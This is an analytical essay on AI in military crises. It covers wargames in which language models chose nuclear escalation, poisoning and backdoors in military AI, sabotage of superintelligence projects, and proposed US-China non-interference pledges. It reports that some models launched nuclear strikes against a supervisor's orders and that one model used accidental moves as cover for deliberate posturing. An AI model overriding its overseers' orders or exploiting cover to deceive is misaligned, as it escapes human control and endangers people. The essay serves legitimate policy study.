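In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams' choices then depended on whether China seemed to want escalation or a return to the status quo. Although this was an accident rather than interference, it illustrates how heavily a failure's consequences depend on how the other side behaves afterwards.

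### How AI systems behave in simulated crises

Researchers have run many simulations, mostly with language models, to find out what kind of advice leaders would get if they consulted AI. Lamparth and colleagues gave their game to both people and three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while the number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The two newer models were more willing than the humans to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were also more inclined than the humans to hold fire until fired upon. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopath" types did not significantly change the results.

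In other experiments, language models made the decisions themselves. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five models tested in the 2024 study, where they directed eight nations, showed a significant initial rise in escalation. They add that Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 12 newer models. Some of these launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and those with better reasoning did no better.

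*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, reports a contrary result. A committee of people and a committee played by GPT-4 each managed the same simulated crisis over a disabled American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. The people kept escalating, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This was a single scenario with an old model, but it shows that using a language model does not automatically lead to aggression.

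In a larger study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64 per cent of its games, and one did so in 86 per cent. No model made a concession, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

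GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This seems to support the claim that leaders act early when they fear losing their chance, but Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from that of the scenarios.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, asked models to make single decisions instead of playing whole games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, 8 per cent of the time, and GLM most often, 23 per cent of the time.

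Stronger models have since replaced most of those in these experiments, so the patterns matter more than the percentages. A bigger limitation is that the experiments test the judgement of AI systems that nobody has interfered with.

Payne's game includes something close to interference. The program occasionally replaced a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars to these accidents, which raised already extreme choices to the highest level of escalation, although some footnotes describe the wars as the model's own decisions. In several games Claude noticed that its opponent could not know a move had been accidental, and used the accident as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

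An order altered by a hacker would look much the same to the opponent. But the accidents in Payne's game happened at random, while an enemy would choose when to interfere. The game also didn't make any player wonder whether its own information was corrupt, which is the situation most central to the case for restraint.

### Predicting and tracing the damage

Military hackers would probably dispute that they cannot predict the effects of their operations, because they study a target for months and a good operation is narrow. Schneider's analysis gives them some support, since it implies that an attack on one or two sensors in a large network will usually achieve very little. Effects are harder to predict at the network's hubs. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that operations against nuclear command, control and communications carry underappreciated risks of organisational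 breakdown, confusion and miscalculation, which depend on how people in the other country behave and not on the quality of the code.

Small changes to a learned system's input can also change its decisions. Jensen and colleagues added a few sentences to their crisis scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was one possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. An attacker who inserted similar sentences into an enemy's system could not predict the effect without knowing which model the enemy used, and might make a nuclear strike more likely.

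The claim that the victim would struggle to trace the damage has better support. Players in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise had what Wehsener and colleagues call "major fears" of data poisoning, especially when they depended on a single system that merged many data streams. They worried that they would distrust the system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. Some proposed going back to the last dataset they knew to be clean, but questioned whether this was possible. The doubts about backdoors described earlier suggest that this concern was reasonable.

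A strange recommendation would not be strong evidence of sabotage either. Jensen and colleagues found that when they ran the same crisis question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five runs produced the same choice only 43 per cent of the time. If an untouched model varies that much, its owner cannot tell from an answer, odd or normal, whether it has been sabotaged.

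An owner with enough time can restore a clean copy or compare the output with other sources, so the premise is strongest where decisions take minutes. The premise also implies that an attacker may benefit from poison that does nothing, as long as the victim knows it might be there. Wehsener and colleagues expect this doubt to produce either inadvertent escalation or paralysis, which are very different outcomes.

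### Fear, overconfidence and the urge to act first

The best evidence on which of these to expect comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Over two years, the researchers ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In one scenario, an equally strong neighbour had seized one of the state's regions. In a second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

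The organisers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Others had the weapon and also learned that the neighbour had one, or neither.

None of the teams that had only the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, even in the second scenario, although they should have been the quickest to do so if fear of losing one's forces led to early action. Only teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, including 21 per cent of those without the vulnerability and 11 per cent of those with it. In the first scenario, 60 per cent of players on the teams that had only the vulnerability said it had made them more restrained. Several explained that they doubted their own weapons would work.

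This is a serious problem for the premise that uncertainty pushes leaders to act early. But the game did reveal a slower danger. Many vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating it or giving launch authority to lower commanders. One team told those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if no nuclear attack had taken place. Such measures reduce the pressure to strike first but make an accidental war more likely.

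In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had the cyber weapon but were not vulnerable to one used it, as did 92 per cent of the teams that had it and were also vulnerable. More than 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans. Players tended to regard it as a covert and less escalatory option, and it encouraged them to go further. Of 43 teams that planned attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included the cyber weapon, and 19 of those combined it with attacks by other means.

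Schneider and colleagues see the main danger in the attacker's confidence, whereas the usual argument emphasizes the victim's fear. This may strengthen the case for the proposed promise, because a promise not to interfere restrains the attacker directly. But it also suggests that the promise would be hard to keep in the very crisis it was made for.

The game has limits as a test. The vulnerable teams knew about their weakness from the start, whereas the deliberate pathway begins when a state discovers its weakness during a crisis. The cyber weapon blocked launches but did not corrupt anyone's information. No live opponent answered the teams' moves, so nobody saw how a vulnerable state would have reacted to the attacks the other teams were planning.

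### What the record of cyber operations shows

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* observes that most writing on military AI concentrates on risks and ethics, including "flash wars", and gives less attention to the bargaining advantages AI might bring. The history of cyber operations is a useful check on this focus on danger, and it is the main objection to the argument that interference makes war more likely.

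Schneider reviews research, including statistical studies of many cyber incidents, work on cyber operations during conventional wars, other war games, and survey experiments. This research does not find that crises involving cyber operations are more violent, and in some cases the operations seem to have reduced tensions.

Scholars offer several explanations for this. The physical effects are usually small and temporary. The tools are hard to build and maintain, which makes them poorly suited to coercion. A hack angers people less than a bombing does. States also have reason to hold back because civilian and military users often share the same networks.

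The reply is that those operations seldom touched nuclear warning or command. Schneider and colleagues note that there is no large collection of cases involving NC3, and that many of the technical facts are probably secret. Some of the explanations for why those operations led to so little escalation also don't apply to NC3. A company can tolerate a temporary outage, but a state at war would find it much harder to tolerate an hour without missile warning. Attackers also have a reason to show restraint against a shared civilian network that may not apply to a dedicated military one.

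Some of the reassurance does carry over. Schneider adds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspected a cyber weakness, which fits the behaviour of the vulnerable teams in the war game. But the officers involved could usually question the evidence in front of them, and it is less clear how they would handle a conclusion that software had assembled from thousands of sources.

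The record is fairly good evidence that interference with an ordinary logistics or targeting model, far from any nuclear system, is unlikely to lead to a wider war. A promise that covered all such models would require states to give up military options for a small gain in safety. The case for a promise is stronger for warning systems, nuclear command and the hubs that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, because there is almost no record for these systems and a mistake could be irreversible.

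## The argument for keeping the freedom to attack

If interference with an ordinary targeting model rarely leads to a wider war, an army that promises to stop interfering gives up something useful and gets little in return. Some critics of such a promise would keep even the dangerous kinds of interference available. They make four independent arguments.

### A lawful target

An army at war may attack the equipment its enemy fights with, including targeting software. It may also deceive the enemy. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, explains that the law of war treats decoys, false signals and most other countermeasures as permitted ruses. A pattern that fools an image classifier is therefore lawful unless it breaks some other rule.

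Interfering with military AI can also reduce harm. A commander who needs to stop an enemy headquarters from directing fire for one night could bomb it, killing the clerks inside and perhaps the family next door, or could corrupt its software. The law requires attackers to take feasible steps to limit civilian harm, but a promise not to interfere with the software could leave bombing as the only option. Some interference, such as a fabric pattern that stops an autonomous gun from recognising soldiers, makes a weapon less violent.

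In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, an American army lawyer, proposes that the United States secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI before any war begins. The article appeared in Articles of War, published by West Point's Lieber Institute. The president would have to approve each operation and notify Congress. Conti thinks the surest but riskiest way to deliver the poison would be through an engineer inside the rival's programme. Poisoning data takes far fewer resources than finding and removing the poison. A rival that merely suspects poisoning may stop trusting its software and return to slower human judgement.

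### When a corrupted weapon kills civilians

A corrupted weapon may still fire, and the person who corrupted it may not control where. In Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines an occupying army whose automatic sentry guns have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. The army's enemy puts a pattern on the shells of toy turtles that makes the guns' software classify them as rifles. A vendor hands out the turtles one market day, and the guns shoot dozens of people on their way home. The scenario is fictional, but researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a turtle like this in 2017, and Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle, with about 90 per cent certainty, however they turned it.

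It matters who counts as the attacker in such a case, because the attacker has stricter duties. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Lawyers increasingly judge an act by the harm it can be expected to cause, so handing out a toy could count as an attack even though it is not violent in itself. An attacker must check that the target is military, take precautions, and call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Someone who only uses a countermeasure must take constant care to spare civilians, but need not weigh their likely deaths against the military gain.

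Kwik proposes to decide the question by what the interfering side wanted and what it could foresee.

| What the interfering side wants | Example | Has that side carried out an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its owner's forces | A backdoor makes a drone treat friendly tanks as hostile | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | The turtles | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| The weapon wastes its fire on anything else | Banners on buildings draw its shots | Yes, if injury or damage is foreseeable |
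| The weapon overlooks its targets | Patterned uniforms | Usually not |
| The weapon makes more errors of any kind | General poisoning | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

The third row has a precedent from the Second World War, when British intelligence fed Germany false reports that caused it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect their military sites and did not want those homes destroyed.

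Other lawyers would leave more of the legal duties with the weapon's owner. Under the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement of the law of war, the owner keeps the attacker's duties if the side that interfered with the weapon foresaw indiscriminate fire but did not intend it. Kwik would transfer those duties to the interfering side, because even a careful owner often cannot detect the manipulation in time. On either view, the owner must keep checking that the system works.

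Under Kwik's test, poisoning a dataset a year before a war is unlikely to count as an attack, because the poisoner cannot foresee where the resulting model will be used. A backdoor probably does count, because its author chooses when to trigger it. The strictest rules therefore tend not to cover the least controllable kind of interference, which is awkward.

Decision-support systems raise a further difficulty because bad advice kills nobody until a commander acts on it. Kwik asks whether the commander was reasonable to follow the advice and whether the saboteur could have foreseen that the commander would, but leaves the answer open. The law is also unsettled on whether tricking a machine into classifying soldiers as Red Cross staff is perfidy, the crime of feigning protected status to betray an enemy's trust. In 2024 Kwik leaned towards the view that only a human can be deceived in this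 sense. White, Kwik and Velenczei returned to the question in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026).

A defender of interference can reply that existing law already distinguishes the turtle from the patterned uniform, so a new promise is unnecessary. Conti accepts limits of this kind, and wants triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. But governments disagree about where the limits are. In *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Articles of War, 2025), the Dutch officers Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers imagine two allies who release the same malware against a common enemy. One considers the operation an attack and applies the full set of rules, while the other does not. Pouw and Pijpers warn that states may design operations to fall just short of what counts as an attack.

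The law is weakest in peacetime, when Conti would begin. Samuel White argues in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) that the law of war can cope with data poisoning once fighting has started. Most poisoning happens earlier, when that law does not yet apply, and the damage can spread to medical systems or the delivery of aid. White turns to the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that appeals to principles of humanity where no specific rule applies, but concedes that it gives no precise rules.

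The legal argument shows only that states may lawfully interfere, and states often promise not to do things the law allows. New START, for example, limited weapons that both parties were entitled to own. An operation against a missile-warning network could comply with every rule in the Protocol and still convince the victim that a nuclear strike was coming.

### What the less dependent side gives up

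Even a mutual promise gives the most protection to the state that relies most on AI. Kwik points out that the side in the turtle story needed no expensive AI of its own, only a 3D printer and a good technical team. For a poor state facing a rich one, such tricks may be among the few affordable ways to counter weapons worth millions.

The size of the problem is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose country A depends heavily on military AI and would lose 8 units of fighting strength if country B interfered freely, while B would lose only 3 if A did the same. In a war, one side's loss is roughly the other's gain. The promise saves A from losing 8 and costs it the chance to inflict 3, so A ends up 5 ahead and B ends up 5 behind. B has a reason to sign only if the promise also makes a wider war less likely and B values that reduction at more than 5. In general, the less dependent state should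 sign when

*value of the escalation avoided > rival's loss from interference − own loss from interference*

For ordinary targeting software, the left side is probably small, and B should refuse. For nuclear warning systems, it could be enormous, because B would also suffer in a nuclear war. This is another reason to limit a promise to cases with significant risks of escalation.

The main objection is that governments may not know whether they are A or B. Conti expects poisoning to give the United States an advantage, but also calls the country "particularly vulnerable" because its military AI draws on open, commercial and foreign data. A government that is equally likely to be either should expect the right side of the inequality to average close to zero, so even a modest reduction in the risk of war would justify the promise.

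A government that has already planted a backdoor in a rival's targeting system, however, knows quite well what it would be giving up, and cannot mention it in the negotiations. A weaker state may also value the risk of a wider war, because it helps keep a stronger enemy cautious. For such a state the left side of the inequality could be negative, even for nuclear systems. The numbers used here are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how common such states are. Judging from them, though, two roughly equal powers seem more likely to agree than a strong one and a weak one.

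### Dangerous systems and careless owners

A promise of restraint would protect bad systems along with good ones. An army might field armed drones that often mistake a farmer with a spade for a soldier with a rifle. Kwik observes that a general loss of accuracy is often enough to make an owner abandon a system, so the army's enemy might get the drones withdrawn by making them even less accurate. If the enemy has promised not to interfere, the drones stay in service.

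The promise might also make owners careless about security. Guarding training data and testing for backdoors cost money, and fear of attack is a strong reason to spend it. Developers already take risky shortcuts. Kwik reports that some pay outsiders to label images, and that even the Pentagon has used gig workers for this in its drone programme.

One problem with this argument is that an inaccurate weapon gets worse before anyone withdraws it, and the drones in the example would probably shoot more farmers in the meantime. A promise between two states also would not remove the need for security, because it would not bind insurgents, criminals or other governments. The owner would still have a legal duty to keep its weapons reliable and protect civilians from their failures.

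Critics can answer that generals spend the most on defending against the enemies they fear most, so few would spend as much to keep out insurgents as to keep out a great power's intelligence service. That seems plausible, though nobody has measured the effect. The argument works best for weapons, because civilians benefit when a dangerous one leaves the battlefield. It works less well for missile warning, because an owner that stops trusting its system may become more dangerous to everyone.

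### The threat of sabotage as a way to keep the peace

The fourth argument is that a state will be slower to start its most dangerous AI projects if it knows its rivals can wreck them. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang set out in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

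MAIM concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. The argument is that a state with sole control of such a system might quickly invent weapons that overwhelmed everyone else, perhaps including their nuclear forces. A state that lost control of it would also endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore feel threatened whether the project succeeded or failed, and would have a motive to stop it.

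The activity most likely to trigger sabotage is an intelligence recursion, the MAIM literature's term for AI systems carrying out AI research by themselves, with each generation building a better one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they think this is the most plausible route to a sudden lead, because it could let a country only months ahead pull far away from its rivals.

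Rivals that saw a recursion coming could respond in stages. They could start with covert operations to spoil a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres or their power supplies. With each step, they would mean to signal growing alarm and a willingness to go further. If every government expects this response, none should think a bid for sole control worth attempting.

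MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the saboteur acts before the danger arrives instead of waiting to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that it can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect it to gain only some years, during which states could negotiate something more reliable.

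Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a description of how states are likely to behave, and do not advocate attacks. To make that behaviour less dangerous, they recommend that states explain their escalation ladders to each other, keep data centres away from cities and allow some inspection of them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should keep discussing which activities are unacceptable, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation. But they also write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" against a large fleet of AIs building their own successors, which comes close to advice.

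### What past sabotage achieved

States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. The most famous case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

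Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, which gives some support to the idea that covert sabotage need not escalate. But the sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme without persuading its government to give it up. Iran repaired the damage and went on to enrich far more uranium. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed its enrichment sites, and the two countries fought a larger war in 2026. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop it. Neither country could strike back at the United States as China could.

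### Visibility, hardening and misjudged thresholds

Critics of MAIM first question whether states could detect a rival's project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the plan assumes. According to Barnett and Scher, a rival has to detect and disable a forbidden project before it reaches a dangerous level, and the time available to do so is called the breakout time. A rival has a fair chance of noticing a breakthrough that needs tens of thousands of chips and a year of training, but perhaps nobody outside the laboratory will notice one that needs only a little extra training of an existing model.

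Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. They cite projections in which a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and say MAIM would encourage states to accept more transparency. The first point is fair, but it does not show that the threat would work, because a government that cannot see its rival's project cannot sabotage it in time and may sabotage a harmless one.

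Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect important AI projects to become much harder to hack or infiltrate, partly because AI will find and fix their software flaws. If hacking and infiltration stop working, the threat of attack will depend on missiles. The two philosophers imagine a government risking nuclear war by firing at a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival is training its most advanced system there. Barnett and Scher add that a project's security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting rival states in.

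Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project is expensive and slows it down, and that a state which protects its project while refusing to negotiate reveals hostile intentions. The inference about intentions seems unreliable, because a laboratory needs much the same security against thieves as against foreign saboteurs.

Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, warned of a "hair-trigger" balance in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. They note that the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and that no rival has tested the limit. But a state that takes down a power grid knows it has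 done so, while a company that gradually hands more of its research to AI may pass no obvious point at which a recursion begins.

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, returned to the dispute in early 2026 with *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment will justify a strike. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. And a state that expects an attack may hurry to finish its work before the attack comes.

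Mazarr proposes a formal American and Chinese commitment not to attack each other's AI progress, the opposite of MAIM. Each country would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and disperse and protect its data centres. Mazarr concedes that the pledge alone would not create enough trust, so the proposal relies mainly on resilience. Combining restraint with stronger security answers part of the complaint about careless owners. The proposal depends on gradual progress, however, and Mazarr acknowledges that a single clear threshold could change how governments behave.

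Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not rule MAIM out, because an uncontrolled race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say whether the race or MAIM raises it more. Their position is reasonable on the available evidence. The case for MAIM is strongest while AI projects are large, visible and easy to disrupt without killing anyone, and weakens as any of these conditions disappears.

### Can the promise and the threat coexist?

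In principle, a state could promise not to attack deployed military AI, such as warning networks and command systems, and still threaten research projects to build superintelligence. Stuxnet similarly damaged an enrichment plant but left Iran's air defences alone. Mazarr's pledge would conflict with MAIM because the pledge protects AI development itself.

The separation is harder to maintain when one data centre both trains models and runs military software, as commercial centres like those Iran struck in the Gulf could. A missile that stops the training run also stops the military software. Officers who lost their intelligence picture during a crisis would have little reason to believe that the attacker had been aiming only at the training run.

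Covert sabotage has the same problem. If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developers fail to notice, and the armed forces later install the finished model, the saboteur has corrupted a military system. Stopping the run or deleting its results would be safer than corrupting it, but also easier to detect.

A government could exploit the overlap. It could run a missile-warning model in the same building as a superintelligence project and claim that the promise protects both. Rivals would then have to tolerate the project they feared most or attack a system they had promised to leave alone.

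Shared safeguards would also make MAIM harder to carry out. Methods for detecting poisoned data or altered weights protect research projects as well as deployed systems, so each improvement would remove some of the less violent options on MAIM's escalation ladder. A state that wanted to keep those options would have a reason to withhold its best safeguards from its rival.

The two policies could therefore coexist only if states kept military systems and superintelligence projects in separate buildings, used different models for them, and let rivals confirm the separation. Armed forces that buy their models and computing power from commercial companies will find this difficult. If one building served both purposes, a government that feared the superintelligence project would have to break its promise or abandon its threat, and its rival could not know in advance which it would choose.

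## What a promise could cover and why a rival might keep it

Even if two governments kept their military systems well separated from their superintelligence projects, they would still have to specify in writing which systems their promise protects and against what, whether it holds once fighting starts, and whether anyone may order an exception. Published proposals differ on these points, sometimes by only a few words, and those differences determine what a general may do.

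### Protecting a system or a function

A promise could range from protecting only the AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including early warning, to protecting every decision-support system an army owns. The narrowest promise would provide most of the benefit, because interference with ordinary targeting software seems unlikely to start a larger war.

*Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) comes closest to setting out a narrow promise in detail. Writing in May, four months before the recommendations described earlier, Tianjiao Jiang urged Washington and Beijing to explore commitments not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3. These would cover data poisoning and cyberattacks on related systems.

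The promise would limit how the United States could use its long-standing "left-of-launch" strategy against China. That strategy, which Jiang mentions, aims to stop enemy missiles before they fire by disabling their electronics or cutting off the systems that command them. The United States would have to give up any part of it that works by corrupting the AI in China's nuclear command.

It is hard to say where NC3 ends. Jiang observes that its nodes may be widely scattered and include civilian equipment, and he wants the two countries to work out which shared nodes they should avoid attacking. China's National Time Service Center would be a difficult case. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the American National Security Agency had been attacking the centre since 2022. Armed forces need accurate time, but so do power grids, banks and telephone networks.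 Putting the centre on a protected list would therefore shelter much of the civilian economy, but omitting it might leave an indirect route to nuclear forces.

Other experts doubt that anyone can draw such lines. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao replies to Sisson that it is often technically infeasible to distinguish nuclear from conventional delivery systems, because many missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both purposes. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, adds in the same exchange that it is extremely difficult to tell from outside which drones or satellites use AI.

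Kahl's point is a problem for any promise that protects only AI. A hacker inside a missile-warning centre may not know which computers run a learned model until the damage is done. A rule that protected missile warning itself, whether people, ordinary software or AI did the work, would be easier to obey. It would cover more equipment, but officers would know in advance what to leave alone.

### Forbidding methods or effects

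A promise could also list forbidden methods. Poisoning and backdoors are the obvious candidates, because their authors usually plant them in peacetime, the victim can rarely undo them, and the damage may spread to bystanders. Jamming is local and temporary, and leaving it out of the ban would spare front-line soldiers from having to guess what kind of drone was overhead. (Major Conti would still object, since poisoning is the tool he most wants to keep.)

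A promise that forbids poisoning and backdoors but allows jamming works badly for nuclear warning. Jamming the link from a warning satellite for ten minutes could frighten a government far more than a backdoor that nobody has triggered. States could forbid all interference with nuclear warning and command, and forbid only poisoning and backdoors elsewhere.

CSET's 2023 brief judges an operation by its risk of escalation. This is the right test in principle, because the purpose is to avoid a wider war. But Sisson observes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of even a broad category of military crisis involving AI. Officers could therefore honestly disagree about the risk of the same operation, and a dishonest officer could always claim that it was insignificant.

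Sisson also suggests setting priorities by counting the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis, or by starting with the systems closest to military use. She acknowledges that both methods are imperfect. They would at least let negotiators agree on a list of protected systems beforehand, so that nobody had to judge the risk just before an operation.

Sisson also distinguishes between disrupting a function and destroying it, and between acts a government intended and acts that were accidental or unauthorised. Kahl proposes that the two countries agree on what these terms mean. The definitions would be useful, but disruption should not be treated as the milder offence, because a corrupted warning can be more dangerous than a missing one.

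Drafters must decide whether an accidental disruption counts as a breach. If it does, the promise may collapse over a software fault, but if it does not, states that attack deliberately will claim the disruption was an accident.

### Peace, crisis and war

Governments could limit the promise to peacetime and crises or keep it in force during a war. The limited version is more realistic for conventional systems, because an army under fire will use whatever works. It would also give some protection during a war. An attacker has to poison a model's training data well before the model is used in battle, and many backdoors also have to be planted early. A state that kept the promise in peacetime would therefore have few such attacks ready when a war began.

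If a promise covering nuclear warning and command lapsed at the outbreak of war, it would end when it was most needed. It would also invite arguments about whether a war had begun. The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan included Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan but, as Perry World House notes, lasted only days. Governments in that position would have little time to settle whether the peacetime rules still applied.

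### Who may give the order

Brookings' September 2026 recommendations, *Advancing human control of military AI*, focus on whether a human starts an attack. Sisson would allow only humans to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, she fears that an autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the victim would struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. In his half of the paper, Jiang adds protections for energy, finance and healthcare to his red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command.

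A rule that only a human may order such attacks is weaker than a ban, because an officer could still order one during a crisis. The rule would remove one cause of war, the attack that nobody ordered, but it might make an ordered attack more alarming. If both governments trusted the rule, the victim of an attack would have to assume that a person had chosen it.

It is also unclear how much a human has to decide. Sun warns that in many systems nominally under human control, the person only gives formal approval. An officer might approve a single operation and leave software to choose a thousand targets. Jiang wants the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise each could use the same words for a different degree of autonomy. A stricter rule could reserve the decision for the head of government, who would then at least have to consider an attack on NC3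 before it happened.

Kahl proposes supplementing the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi with a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. This pledge would restrict the tools an attacker may use. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) includes a similar red line against AI-directed strikes on nuclear command and warning. The article, by a former American nuclear war planner, also calls for a credible risk that a rival's "reckless superintelligence bid" would be sabotaged, so the combination of promise and threat discussed earlier has at least one supporter.

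The proposals differ most clearly when applied to particular operations. In this table, "general" means any human with the authority to order an attack.

| Operation | CSET's 2023 brief | Kahl's pledge | Jiang in May 2026 | Sisson in September 2026 | Jiang in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general orders hackers without AI tools to corrupt the AI that reads missile-warning data | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
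| A general orders AI agents to do it | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| An AI agent does it without an order | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A general orders hackers to poison an ordinary targeting system | Usually allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Jiang's May proposal is the only one that clearly rules out every attack on the AI in missile warning. His September red line is less demanding, perhaps partly because the September paper appeared shortly before government talks on AI and a meeting between Trump and Xi. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

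### Starting where AI meets nuclear weapons

Perry World House makes a broader case for beginning with nuclear systems. Traditional nuclear diplomacy has stalled. A few months after New START expired, the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the most basic principles. Worry about AI, however, has created momentum for international cooperation and already led to some modest progress on nuclear risks. The researchers therefore hope to make nuclear risk reduction part of the work on AI. China would join such talks as one of the world's two leading AI powers, and the researchers want to find measures that Beijing might accept.

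AI poses its own obstacles to an agreement. The technology changes fast, governments like to keep their options open while it is new, and private companies do much of the work. Perry World House considers these obstacles real but often overstated. The pace that matters for an agreement is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, and large organisations absorb it slowly enough that an agreement reached now would apply to systems still developing years later. Commercial involvement can also help, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, and negotiators can refer to them without exposing a secret programme.

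Maven's slow spread through the American military supports the point about absorption, but attackers can use new techniques without waiting for a bureaucracy. Somebody could invent a new way to poison data next month and use it against a system that took an army five years to adopt. This favours a promise that names protected systems over one that lists forbidden techniques.

Treating nuclear command separately has some international support. According to the South China Morning Post, Robin Geiss, the head of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic at present. But he says countries broadly agree that AI should be kept strictly out of nuclear command and control.

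If governments followed that principle completely, there would be no AI in NC3 for a promise to protect. They do not appear to. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it to interpret vast streams of data. That mission extends beyond NC3, so the statement does not show exactly where the AI is, but it suggests that even a narrow promise would cover systems that exist.

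Perry World House's argument is about cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons in general, and a promise not to interfere is only one possible result. Less demanding measures may sensibly cover more than nuclear weapons. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the American research organisation CNAS, recommends extending the talks to conventional weapons so that each side can learn to tell the other's accidents from its intentional acts. An army gives up very little by discussing what happens when an autonomous ship collides with a rival's vessel, but it would give up much more by promising not to interfere with such ships.

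### Why a rival might keep its word

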